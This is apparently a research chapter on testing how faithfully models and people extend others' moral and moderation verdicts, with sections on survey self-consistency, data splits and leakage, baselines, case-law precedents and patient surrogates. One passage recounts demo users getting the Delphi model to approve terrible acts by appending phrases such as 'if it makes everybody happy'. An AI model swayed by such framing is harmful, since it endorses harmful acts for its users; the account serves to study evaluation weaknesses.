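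Close calls are a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score both patients in a pair. On the hard pairs, people's choices were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers point out that a person who scores both patients nearly equally may simply be indifferent. She could pick A one day and B the next without making a mistake or changing her view.

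The researchers also checked whether each person's general way of deciding stayed the same between sessions. They fitted a separate model to each session's answers and applied the models to every possible pair of patients, which came to 5.76 million pairs in the second survey. Two models of the same person gave the same answer on 79.6% of the pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. This comparison understates people's consistency because the models of the same person were each fitted to one session, so they contain more error than the models of different people, which were fitted to all of each person's sessions. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions still agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the 20-point shortfall from perfect agreement may therefore come from fitting each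 model to about 60 answers.

### Four groups of participants

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a later, larger survey, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with 1,410 participants and five planned sessions about two days apart. They analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions without failing an attention check. Each session again had 60 pairs, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The patients now differed on up to eight features.

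The six repeated pairs varied in how much the features conflicted. In two pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In another two, each patient had the advantage on two features and the remaining four were tied. In the last two, each patient had the advantage on four. In one of these, patient A has waited longer, could work more hours after the transplant and has no convictions for violent crime, while patient B has two. But B has four children to A's two and would gain 15 years of life to A's 10.

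On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often on the lopsided pairs. Participants who relied on many features answered less consistently than those who relied on a few.

Someone can repeat all six answers and still decide the other pairs differently from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues therefore also measured *model stability*. They fitted a logistic model to each person's answers in each session, compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs, and corrected for chance agreement, much as kappa does. Agreement was slightly lower between sessions that were further apart in time (correlation −0.12).

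The researchers then split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | Participants | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
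| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features and kept changing their weights |

The cut-offs are medians, so about half of the participants automatically count as unstable on each measure. The group sizes therefore don't show how common serious instability is. The changes in the last group's weights are also hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues report that these changes correlate at 0.74 with session number, but their measure is a running total of squared changes, which can never go down.

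### What instability does to prediction

The same survey shows that people with less stable answers are harder to predict. For each participant, the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of the answers and tested it on the other 20%. These networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The researchers also trained a single model for everyone by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on half of all the answers. The gap for that model was only 5 points.

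The pooled model made more errors than the individual networks in every group, so the smaller gap is not a reason to prefer it. Since the gap shrank by 11 points, switching to the pooled model must have raised error rates by 11 points more for the most stable participants, whose personal habits were most worth learning, than for the least stable.

A gap between the groups is nearly inevitable, because answers picked more or less at random can't be predicted, so the gap can't show whether people were changing their views. The way error grows over time is more informative, because pure randomness would make tomorrow's answers as hard to predict as next week's. When the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones, error for the least stable group rose with the number of comparisons since training. The rise was significant for models trained on the first, third and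 fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for the second. It was also modest. For models trained on the first session, the regression implies about 3 extra points of error for each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons, assuming it uses the natural logarithm.

It is unclear how well these figures would apply to a real panel. The participants were laypeople who decided about invented patients and had nothing at stake, and Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or kidney patients might show a different amount of instability, for different reasons. Both teams also excluded sessions with failed attention checks and lost many participants, so the people who remained were probably more careful than average. Those who finished all five sessions of the larger survey took only about eight days, whereas a content-moderation panel may sit for years, through elections, wars and new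 kinds of abuse. The kidney surveys are a decent guide to how much the panel members' judgments would vary from week to week, but not to how far the panel's standards would drift over a term.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

Moral judgments about sacrificing one life to save five are similarly unstable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could make this sacrifice. Participants rated whether the person should do it from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"). They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the repeats less obvious.

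The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. Participants changed about half of their ratings, by nearly two points on average, and 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, turning "should" into "should not" or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto the midpoint or off it. If the possible verdicts are "should", "should not" and "neither", participants agreed with themselves about 75% of the time. By the formula given earlier, the ceiling on accuracy is then between 75% and 87%. Of the participants, 54% reversed themselves on at least one dilemma.

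Judgments about these dilemmas don't appear unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas set one moral concern directly against another. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues that also found a correlation of 0.66, and other questionnaires on moral judgment and moral values with figures from 0.44 to 0.82. The comparison is loose because those questionnaires used different scales and intervals.

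### Error or better judgment

Suppose a member of the moderation panel votes to keep a post in March and to remove the same post in April. The tester has to decide which vote the extended judgment should match.

One view is that the change is noise and the tester should average it out. The target is then the member's usual verdict over many showings, and an old vote is as good as a new one. The evidence about close calls fits this view well, as does Boerstler and colleagues' moral argument that nobody should lose a kidney because of a participant's passing mood. Some answers may not express an opinion at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) revive a finding that Philip Converse reported in 1964: on several political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave close to random answers. Survey researchers call these *non-attitudes*,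 answers from people who have no view but want to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

A tester who drops the judges who waver most may end up measuring fidelity to a different panel. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters from data that developers use to train language models, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. They also report that the inconsistency was directionally biased, whereas removing random noise should not shift verdicts in a particular direction.

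The other answer is that the later verdict is better because the judge has thought more about it, so the extension should follow it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation, using two of the hard pairs from the earlier surveys. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while they were explaining themselves. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should be irrelevant, but then found that they did matter as a sign of quality of life. Two others changed their opinion about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. These are small numbers, and an interviewer's question can suggest that an answer needs changing. The four also changed their views on which features matter, but not always on which patient should get the kidney.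 Still, a model trained on what they said at the start of the interview would have learned some opinions that they later gave up.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalizes the idea that later views should count. Its criterion, *reflective endorsement*, is the degree to which a person still supports an outcome when she judges it by the preferences she ends up with. A judge may endorse her April verdict in May and regret it by December, so the result depends on when she is asked, and the criterion doesn't specify a date.

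In the larger kidney survey, the participants with stable answers used fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been getting tired, in which case their early verdicts are the better ones. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case the extension should follow the later verdicts. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

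A person may also answer the same question differently without having changed her values or misread anything. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who holds several priorities at once, none of which overrides the others. Their example is a choice between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers. If a survey forces her to choose, she may answer arbitrarily and give a different answer next time. Averaging her answers or taking the latest one would then attribute to her a preference she doesn't have.

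### Data that could separate them

A good first step is to preserve the order of each judge's verdicts. Suppose one judge's five verdicts on a post are keep, keep, remove, remove, remove, and another's are remove, keep, remove, keep, remove. Both judges are 60% stable, but the first seems to have changed her mind, while the second seems unable to decide.

Even three showings help. Suppose a judge removes a post with probability $q$ each time, independently of her earlier verdicts. If her first two verdicts differ, the probability that the third differs from the second is

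$$\frac{q(1-q)q + (1-q)q(1-q)}{2q(1-q)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $q$. Pure noise therefore means that half of all changed verdicts change back the next time. If the judge had changed her mind for good, hardly any would.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 241 of their participants rate the dilemmas a third time. The odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for ratings that had reversed between the first and second as for ratings that hadn't. The researchers conclude that the changes generally didn't last, and so probably didn't come from reasons. That conclusion may be too strong. Overall, 12% of ratings reversed between the second and third rounds. Combined with the fivefold odds, this implies that about a third of the earlier reversals reversed again. The calculation is rough, because the odds come from a model that adjusts for the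 participant and the dilemma. But a third is less than the half or so that noise alone would produce, and much more than the 9% or so among ratings that hadn't reversed before. A mixture of noise and lasting change would fit these figures better than either alone.

The spacing of repeats can also help separate noise from changes of view or circumstances. A judge who sees a post twice in one sitting has little time to reconsider it, so differences between those two verdicts are mostly noise, though she may remember her first vote and repeat it. Any extra disagreement between verdicts a month apart is more likely to reflect a change of view or circumstances. The larger kidney survey showed each repeated pair twice per session, so its data could support this comparison, but its response stability figures combine all the showings.

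To find out whether reflection causes the changes, the tester has to control who reflects. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving participants arguments against some of their judgments between rounds. A panel could do this for a random half of its disputed posts. If members change more verdicts on those posts than on the rest, and keep the new verdicts in a third round, the arguments probably caused the changes. This wouldn't show that the new verdicts are better, since a skilled but one-sided argument could have the same effect. The panel would therefore need to see the best case for both sides.

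Asking people why they changed is less reliable. In the dilemma study, 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their minds, and they made 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. But people can be wrong about their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A judge who accepts a verdict she never gave may also give sincere reasons for it. It would be safer to show her both of her verdicts, each with the reasons she wrote down at the time, and ask which she now prefers without saying which came later.

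Finally, the tester can let judges say that they can't decide. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. Allowing this would also change what counts as a faithful extension. If a panel member says she is torn over a post, a model that confidently removes it misrepresents her, even if she would have voted to remove it when forced to choose.

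## Predicting verdicts on held-out cases

Anyone who tests a method on held-out cases has to choose which verdicts to hide, and this choice can change the score more than the choice of method. Verdicts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole illustrate this. People there describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and commenters answer YTA ("you're the asshole") or NTA ("not the asshole"). In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) used about 210,000 of these verdicts, from 13,000 commenters on 21,000 posts. They trained models to predict how a given commenter would judge a given post from the post's title and the commenter's other comments.

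### Which verdicts to hide

Plepi and colleagues divided the verdicts into training and test sets in three ways. The table shows the accuracy of one of their models, which represents each commenter by an average of her past comments, next to the accuracy of always answering NTA.

| Test set | Model | Always NTA |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts picked at random | 86.1% | 70% |
| Verdicts by new commenters, on posts that may be familiar | 86.0% | 70% |
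| Verdicts on new posts, by commenters who may be familiar | 66.5% | 71% |

There are about ten verdicts per post, so a random split of the verdicts leaves most test posts in the training set too, with verdicts from other commenters. The model can learn that nearly everyone sided with a certain bride against her mother-in-law, and predict the same verdict from the next commenter. Splitting by commenter doesn't prevent this. On new posts, the model and the other four that Plepi and colleagues tried all did worse than always answering NTA ("not the asshole").

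Accuracy is a slightly unfair measure of these models, because their training compensated for the rarity of YTA, which can lower accuracy on the more common verdict. Plepi and colleagues therefore also report *macro F1*. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts that verdict with the share of real instances it finds. Macro F1 averages the two verdicts' scores. Always answering NTA would score about 42%, and guessing at random in proportion to the actual verdicts would score 50%. The model scored 56% on new posts, so it had learned something, though much less than you would expect from an accuracy of 86%.

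In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) repeated the three splits while varying the information the model was given about each commenter, such as her opinions, hobbies or family. All 14 versions scored between 85.7% and 85.9% on the random split, and between 64.8% and 67.8% on new posts. Scores on the random split barely differed, probably because the model relied mostly on recognising posts from its training data.

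A good score on randomly hidden verdicts supports only the claim that the method can fill in missing votes on cases that other judges have already decided. This would help a moderation panel whose members are often away. To claim that a method extends verdicts to new cases, the tester has to hide whole cases, including every judge's verdict on them.

Hiding whole judges tests whether the method would work for people who never sat on the panel, which matters if the site plans to replace panel members. Ideally the test would pair new judges with new cases, but that discards a lot of data. Suppose every judge decides every case, and the tester reserves 20% of the judges and 20% of the cases. Only 4% of the verdicts pair a reserved judge with a reserved case. Another 32% pair a reserved judge with an ordinary case or the reverse, and the tester has to discard those. Plepi and colleagues decided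 against this design because losing the data would have complicated the comparison.

Whole cases hidden at random will still resemble the rest. If the site is likely to receive new kinds of post, the tester should hide an entire topic, such as every post about elections, and train on the others. A good score then suggests that the method can apply the judges' standards to at least one unfamiliar topic, and good scores on several hidden topics would be stronger evidence. An easier check is to break down the ordinary score by topic. When Plepi and colleagues did this for new posts, the model's macro F1 was 66% on family conflicts but only 59% on conflicts between people such as co-workers or strangers.

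Delphi was an early example of a model that failed on unfamiliar cases. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgments, released it in 2021, and described it in a journal article in 2025. The first version of their paper reported up to 92.1% accuracy, as judged by human raters. But visitors to the public demo soon got Delphi to approve of terrible acts by adding phrases such as "if it makes everybody happy". Few people would write such questions for a training set, so a test set from the same source would rarely contain them.

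Splitting by date comes closest to how a site would use the method. The tester trains on the panel's decisions up to June, for example, and tests on those from July onwards. This captures new slang, new scandals and changes in the judges. In the larger kidney survey, predictions for the least consistent participants got worse as the number of comparisons since training grew. A good score shows that old verdicts were still a reliable guide over that interval, but not that they will be in three years. If the score falls month by month, the site learns roughly how often to consult the panel again.

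### How hidden verdicts leak

Near-duplicates can undermine even a careful split. The annotation tool in *Case Law Grounding* shows a Reddit comment inviting readers to a chat server for a Roblox game. If someone had posted it 50 times and moderators had removed every copy, a random split would put copies on both sides. A method that only matched text would then predict the held-out removals correctly, even if it couldn't predict the moderators' decisions on different comments.

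The remedy is to measure how similar the cases are to one another, group the near-copies and keep each group on one side of the split. Cases the tester repeated to measure self-agreement should be grouped in the same way. But the 10,000 posts the model will judge may also contain plenty of copies, and judging those correctly is useful, so the tester can report two scores, one on a realistic mix of posts and one on posts with no close match among the precedents.

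A judge's written reasons can also reveal her verdict. In a separate task, Plepi and colleagues gave the model the commenter's own comment with the phrases that state the verdict removed, and the best accuracy on new posts rose from about 70% to 84%. The higher figure doesn't measure prediction, because the model could infer the verdict from the comment. A model can fairly use the judge's reasons for old cases, but her reasons for a held-out verdict have to be hidden along with the verdict. Both also have to be hidden from anyone who writes rules or adjusts prompts, because a person who has read the 50 held-out verdicts can pass information about them to the model without meaning to.

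A language model may also have seen the test cases during its original training. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) avoids trolley and lifeboat problems because people have discussed them online for years. It instead uses *MoralChoice*, a collection of newly written dilemmas, but that collection has been public since 2023, so newer models may well have seen it. Cases written or posted after the model's training ended are safer, but a model that can search the web could still find the panel's rulings if they are published.

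Collecting new verdicts on old cases solves part of the problem, since a model may have memorized a public post without knowing how a new panel voted on it. But if it remembers how other people reacted to the post, it can still guess the panel's verdict. The test already needs a run in which the model sees none of the panel's verdicts, and that run gives an idea of how well the model can predict them from what it already knew.

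### What to compare the score with

An accuracy of 75% means little until the tester knows how accurate simpler methods would be. The simplest is to predict the most common verdict every time. When the test is on individual judges, this should be each judge's own most common verdict, because a panel member who removes nearly everything is easy to predict, and high accuracy on that member's verdicts is weak evidence that a model is good.

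A second baseline is a *nearest-neighbour* vote. A program finds perhaps 15 past cases whose wording is closest to the new case and adopts their most common verdict, without anybody reading them. If a language model reasons about precedents at length but can't beat this vote, it uses more computation without matching the original judges any better.

Written rules alone are a good baseline for testing whether past cases add something, provided the rules themselves are good. Most sites' published guidelines are vague, and moderators don't always follow them, so a method may outperform them only because it had some information about real decisions that the guidelines lack. Rules that someone wrote after studying the same 150 training verdicts would be a stronger baseline.

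The last reference point, the best possible precedent, counts a case as correct if any of the retrieved precedents has the right verdict. This is the score of a decider who always picks the right precedent when there is one. It is useful for finding failures of retrieval, because if no retrieved precedent has the right verdict, no selection method can help. For keep-or-remove decisions, it quickly becomes useless as an upper limit as more precedents are retrieved. Suppose moderators removed 30% of past posts and the program retrieves 15 of them at random. The chance that none of the 15 is a removal is $0.7^{15}$, or about 0.5%, so the best possible precedent is right more than 99% of the time. With a single random precedent, the figure would be 58%. This limit also doesn't account for how often the judges contradict themselves, so it can't replace the agreement ceiling.

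### How many cases are enough

If a method is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent test cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 200 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.028, or 5.5 points either way. With the 50 posts held out from the panel's decisions, the margin is 11 points, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 69% to 91%. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes nearly 700 cases.

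Verdicts by the same judge are not independent, because some judges are easier to predict than others. If each judge contributes $m$ verdicts and the correlation between the method's successes on any two verdicts by one judge is $\rho$, the margin grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If the 200 verdicts come from 20 judges with ten each, and $\rho$ is 0.1, the factor is $\sqrt{1.9}$, or 1.38, and the margin grows from 5.5 to 7.6 points. Verdicts can also cluster by case, since ten people's verdicts on one post contain much less information about new posts than one verdict on each of ten posts.

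Comparing two methods takes fewer cases if both decide the same ones. The difference between their scores then depends only on the cases that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. If method A alone is right on 24 of the 200 cases and method B alone on 10, A leads by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points. If the two methods had scored 80% and 73% on separate sets of 200 cases, the margin would have been 8.3 points, and the lead could easily have been due to chance.

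### Case law grounding against written rules

The 2025 published version of *Case Law Grounding* reports the most direct test of whether precedents help people and models match a group's past decisions. For each new case, a program retrieves the 15 past cases with the most similar text. The decider, a person or a language model, then marks each one as a precedent or as not applicable. The most common verdict among the chosen precedents becomes the decision, and the closest case breaks ties. The decision is *binding* because the decider has no say in it beyond choosing the precedents. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, assessed one precedent at a time and never gave its own verdict.

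Chen and Zhang compared this with deciders who saw written rules and no precedents. In one task, 35 participants recruited from three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments from those communities. In the other, 60 crowd workers who had all seen toxic content online rated how toxic posts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The design was split evenly between people who had also been targets of such content and people who had not. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate deciders were with binding precedents than with rules.

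| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

All ten differences favour precedents, and eight are statistically significant, so the advantage over these rules is probably real. The individual figures are much less certain. Each participant judged one batch of ten cases. The study used three batches for r/AmItheAsshole, two for r/Games and one for r/Coronavirus, so the human result for r/Coronavirus is based on ten comments. With the planned three people in each condition, a gain of 23.3 points is seven more correct verdicts out of 30.

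After choosing precedents, the participants also gave their own final verdict, which they could base on something else. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules. People apparently chose useful precedents and then overruled them. This makes sense if their standards differed from those of the moderators or the earlier raters, because a binding vote keeps the participants' opinions out of the result. It is also unclear how much their choice of precedents contributed. Chen and Zhang plot the score of a vote among all the retrieved cases, but their significance tests compare precedents with rules, not with this vote.

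In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed. Verdicts that people gave freely after seeing precedents beat rules by 20 points, although binding precedents brought no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community is more tolerant than the others and that its moderators tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases, which could make the difference between rules and precedents harder to see. That might explain the small gain from binding precedents, but not why people did so much better when they could ignore the precedents. With 30 comments, the result could also be due to luck.

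Accuracy stopped improving at about three retrieved cases for one group of raters and five for r/Coronavirus, while r/Games was still improving at ten. Results were erratic with only one to three cases, and a site can't know in advance how many it can retrieve before accuracy stops improving. A language model can easily process 15 cases, but that is a lot for a person to read.

The original judges, whose verdicts counted as correct, were Reddit moderators and crowd workers from an earlier study. For the Reddit comments, the correct verdicts were the moderators' recorded decisions. For the toxicity ratings, they were the crowd workers' average ratings, rounded to a whole number. The participants supplied none of these verdicts and served as a human method for extending them. That is a reasonable design for a site that wants ordinary members to apply its moderators' standards. But the moderators'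 recorded decisions don't establish how they would vote if they saw a comment again, or whether they agree with one another. Moderators may also never have looked at some of the comments marked "keep".

The rounded averages may also have favoured precedents. If five raters give a post 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, the average is 2.6 and the "correct" rating is 3, which none of them gave. A decision based on precedents follows other rounded averages, so it will also tend towards the middle of the scale, while a person working from written rules is more likely to use the ends. Some of the gain in the two rater groups could come from this difference rather than from a better understanding of what the group finds toxic.

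Chen and Zhang split the data at random, using a tenth as precedents and another tenth as test cases. They also left out communities whose decisions leaned heavily towards "keep" or "remove". This makes the comparison more informative, because always giving the same verdict can't score very well, but verdicts on a real stream of comments are likely to be more lopsided. They checked archived copies of the communities' rules and found no significant changes over the period of the cases. This makes shifting standards less of a concern, but it doesn't replace splitting the cases by date.

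### Predicting one person from a few of her verdicts

A group record can't show whether a method would match one panel member. The method needs her own verdicts for that, and she may not have given many. Henderson and colleagues found that a few verdicts can help if they are relevant. On new Reddit posts, a model given no information about the commenter was right 67.0% of the time. Adding five of the commenter's comments at random left accuracy almost unchanged at 67.1%, but adding the five most similar to the new post raised it to 71.4%. Always answering NTA would score about the same, though macro F1 also rose, from 56.0% to 62.6%. Using all of the commenter's comments was worse than using the five similar ones.

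Leonardelli and colleagues' *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted the labels that particular people gave in four datasets, on questions such as whether a remark is sarcastic. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, won with a language model prompted with as many of the person's earlier labels as would fit, and they found these examples crucial to its performance. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, used about ten examples per person and found that this could predict individual labels effectively. Judging sarcasm differs from judging morality, but predicting either kind of judgment requires the method to learn where one person draws the line.

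A language model may be the wrong tool for predicting moral choices with a few set features. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 20 of a person's own decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, and the examples improved the models' predictions little or not at all. A small model fitted to the same examples reached 82.4% accuracy, or 76.1% when people could also say they were undecided. Twenty decisions can be enough to estimate a handful of weights for features such as age and drinking habits. Moderation posts don't come with such a list of features, so the small model's advantage may not carry over to them.

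He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tested predicting individuals' verdicts on ordinary text. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose one or answered "neutral". Some judged helpfulness, some judged harmlessness and ten judged both. Each annotator gave 100 verdicts per task, for a total of 4,200. The researchers held out 60 of each 100 and drew one to eight examples for the prompt from the other 40. Some prompts added the reasons the annotator gave aloud while watching a replay of her session. Others added a log of her clicks and reading times.

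The best version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the annotator's reasons. It matched 58.1% of her verdicts on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, which was 9.9 and 5.8 points more than the same model without examples. He and colleagues picked this version from 64 combinations by its score on the same held-out verdicts, and picking this way tends to exaggerate the gain. Verdicts with reasons improved accuracy by an average of 5.3 points on harmlessness and 4.1 on helpfulness across all four models and all numbers of examples. The click logs mostly made predictions worse.

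The study also shows how much clustering by annotator can widen the margin of error. Each task had 1,260 held-out verdicts. If these were independent, the margin for the harmlessness score would be 2.7 points. But accuracy varied between annotators, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points. With 21 annotators per task, that gives a standard error of 2.5 points (11.6/√21) and a margin of about 5, nearly twice as large.

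To check that the model was learning about each annotator and not just about the task, He and colleagues replaced the annotator's examples with other people's. The model did better with the annotator's own examples, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. This small effect is the study's best evidence that language models can pick up something individual from a few verdicts. But always predicting each annotator's most common verdict did about as well as the method, scoring 1.9 points higher on harmlessness and 4.2 lower on helpfulness. Neither difference was significant.

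He and colleagues put more weight on the cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the people who judged the same pair, which were a little over a fifth of the total. Their method predicted the annotator's exact verdict in about 36% of these cases, whereas predicting the majority verdict gets all of them wrong. But picking one of the three answers at random would get 33% right, so most of that success requires no knowledge of the annotator.

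Annotators who often disagreed with the others were harder to predict, and so were those who often chose "neutral", especially on helpfulness. Some of them may have had subtle standards that eight examples couldn't convey, while others may have been nearly indifferent and likely to answer differently the next day. The researchers didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair again, so they can't tell these explanations apart or say how far 58% is from the highest achievable score. All the models they used date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A moderation panel that wants to try this on its own members should have each one explain some verdicts aloud and judge some posts twice.

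## Evidence from patients' relatives and from courts

When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide about treatment, doctors usually ask a relative. Under the *substituted judgment* standard, the relative should choose what the patient would have chosen, even if the relative would prefer something else. The patient is the original judge and the relative extends the patient's judgment, so studies of how well relatives predict patients' choices are also studies of fidelity.

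### How often relatives are right

In the usual study, researchers ask patients who can still answer for themselves which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and separately ask a relative of each patient to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months her doctor thinks she is unlikely to wake up. The patient is asked whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates, who were mostly relatives, predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time.

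Surrogates picked by the patients predicted their wishes no better than the next of kin the law would appoint. Discussing those wishes beforehand didn't help either. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, such talks seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, so a surrogate's confidence is poor evidence that she is right.

One source of error is that people assume their partners think as they do. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partner, and to predict what their partner would choose. Participants predicted choices similar to their own, but were more willing to accept a life-saving treatment that might reduce quality of life when deciding for their partner. If this is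 typical, relatives' predictions err towards their own wishes and their decisions towards treatment. A tester should therefore ask a language model what the panel would decide about a post, not what should happen to it.

A relative can score fairly well without knowing anything about the patient, by projecting her own wishes. Suppose a scenario splits patients 80 to 20, and a relative's views are no closer to the patient's than a stranger's would be. If she gives her own answer, she will be right 68% of the time, by the formula for two random judges. This matches the review's figure only by coincidence, because real scenarios split people in different proportions.

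### A rule that knows nothing about the patient

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), the same three researchers then compared surrogates with a simple rule. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it gave her at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule came from surveys of the American public, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

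On the scenarios usable in the comparison, the rule, which ignored everything about the individual patient, was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. The surrogates scored ten points higher here than in the full review, and the researchers suspect this is because the comparison left out many of the harder scenarios. So the choice of scenarios may have affected accuracy much more than whether the surrogates or the rule made the prediction.

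The surrogates probably knew something about the patients, or shared their views. If the rule always picked the majority's answer, the average majority was 78.5%, and two randomly chosen patients would agree between 66% and 78.5% of the time. The surrogates were at the top of that range, which strangers would reach only if every scenario produced either unanimity or an even split. But the rule had the advantage of never guessing the minority answer.

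One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers chose part of the rule for the same scenarios they used to test it. Many scenarios gave no exact odds of recovery, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal when the wording was negative and acceptance when it was positive. A rule this simple left little room for tuning, but new scenarios would have made a cleaner test.

### Patients change their answers too

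Studies of seriously ill patients give some idea of how well anyone could predict their choices. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues studied 104 patients whose doctors expected them to live six months at most. They asked the patients whether they preferred care that would prolong life or care that would keep them comfortable. The patients split 53% to 47%, and 81% gave the same answer a month later. If the changes were random, no method could have predicted the patients' answers more than about 81–89% of the time. A patient's own answer from a month earlier seems a better guide than a relative's guess, although the relatives in the 2006 review were answering different questions about different patients.

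Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, report a more alarming figure. In ten of the 25 studies they reviewed, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. When a study gave several estimates, the reviewers used the highest. The share of patients who change at least once also rises with the number of times researchers ask, even if patients never become less consistent. Suppose a patient choosing between two options has a 90% chance of giving her usual answer each time. The chance that her answers aren't all the same is 18% if researchers ask twice, 41% if they ask five times and 52% if they ask seven times, the most in any of the 25 studies.

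Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed their preferences rose with the number of times researchers asked, but not with the length of follow-up. Random variation would produce roughly this pattern, whereas a steady change of view should show up more over longer periods. This is weak evidence because there were only 15 studies, and some of the changes had identifiable causes. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive care, and in another, recently hospitalised patients were more likely to start preferring to die at home.

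### Software that predicts patients' preferences

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing the crude rule with a *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, their values and the treatments they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

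Researchers have since built working predictors. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if her heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third also used more information about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

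The 70.6% score is impressive only if always predicting the more common answer would have scored much lower. The researchers used *fivefold cross-validation*, which divides the data into five parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other four. This tests the model on new people, but with a question that many others answered in the training data. It doesn't test whether the model can predict a person's wishes about a treatment not covered in that data, or her wishes five years from now.

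In a more ambitious proposal, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a language model could be fine-tuned on a patient's own writing and other information about her, so that it would answer as she would. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they have not yet finished and formally tested a prototype. They are encouraged by the Swiss result and by a study in which a language model, given interviews, predicted people's attitudes with "about 85%" accuracy. That figure appears to be the normalised accuracy of 0.85 from Park and colleagues, whose simulations matched 68.85% of people's actual answers, about the same share that relatives predict correctly in the medical studies.

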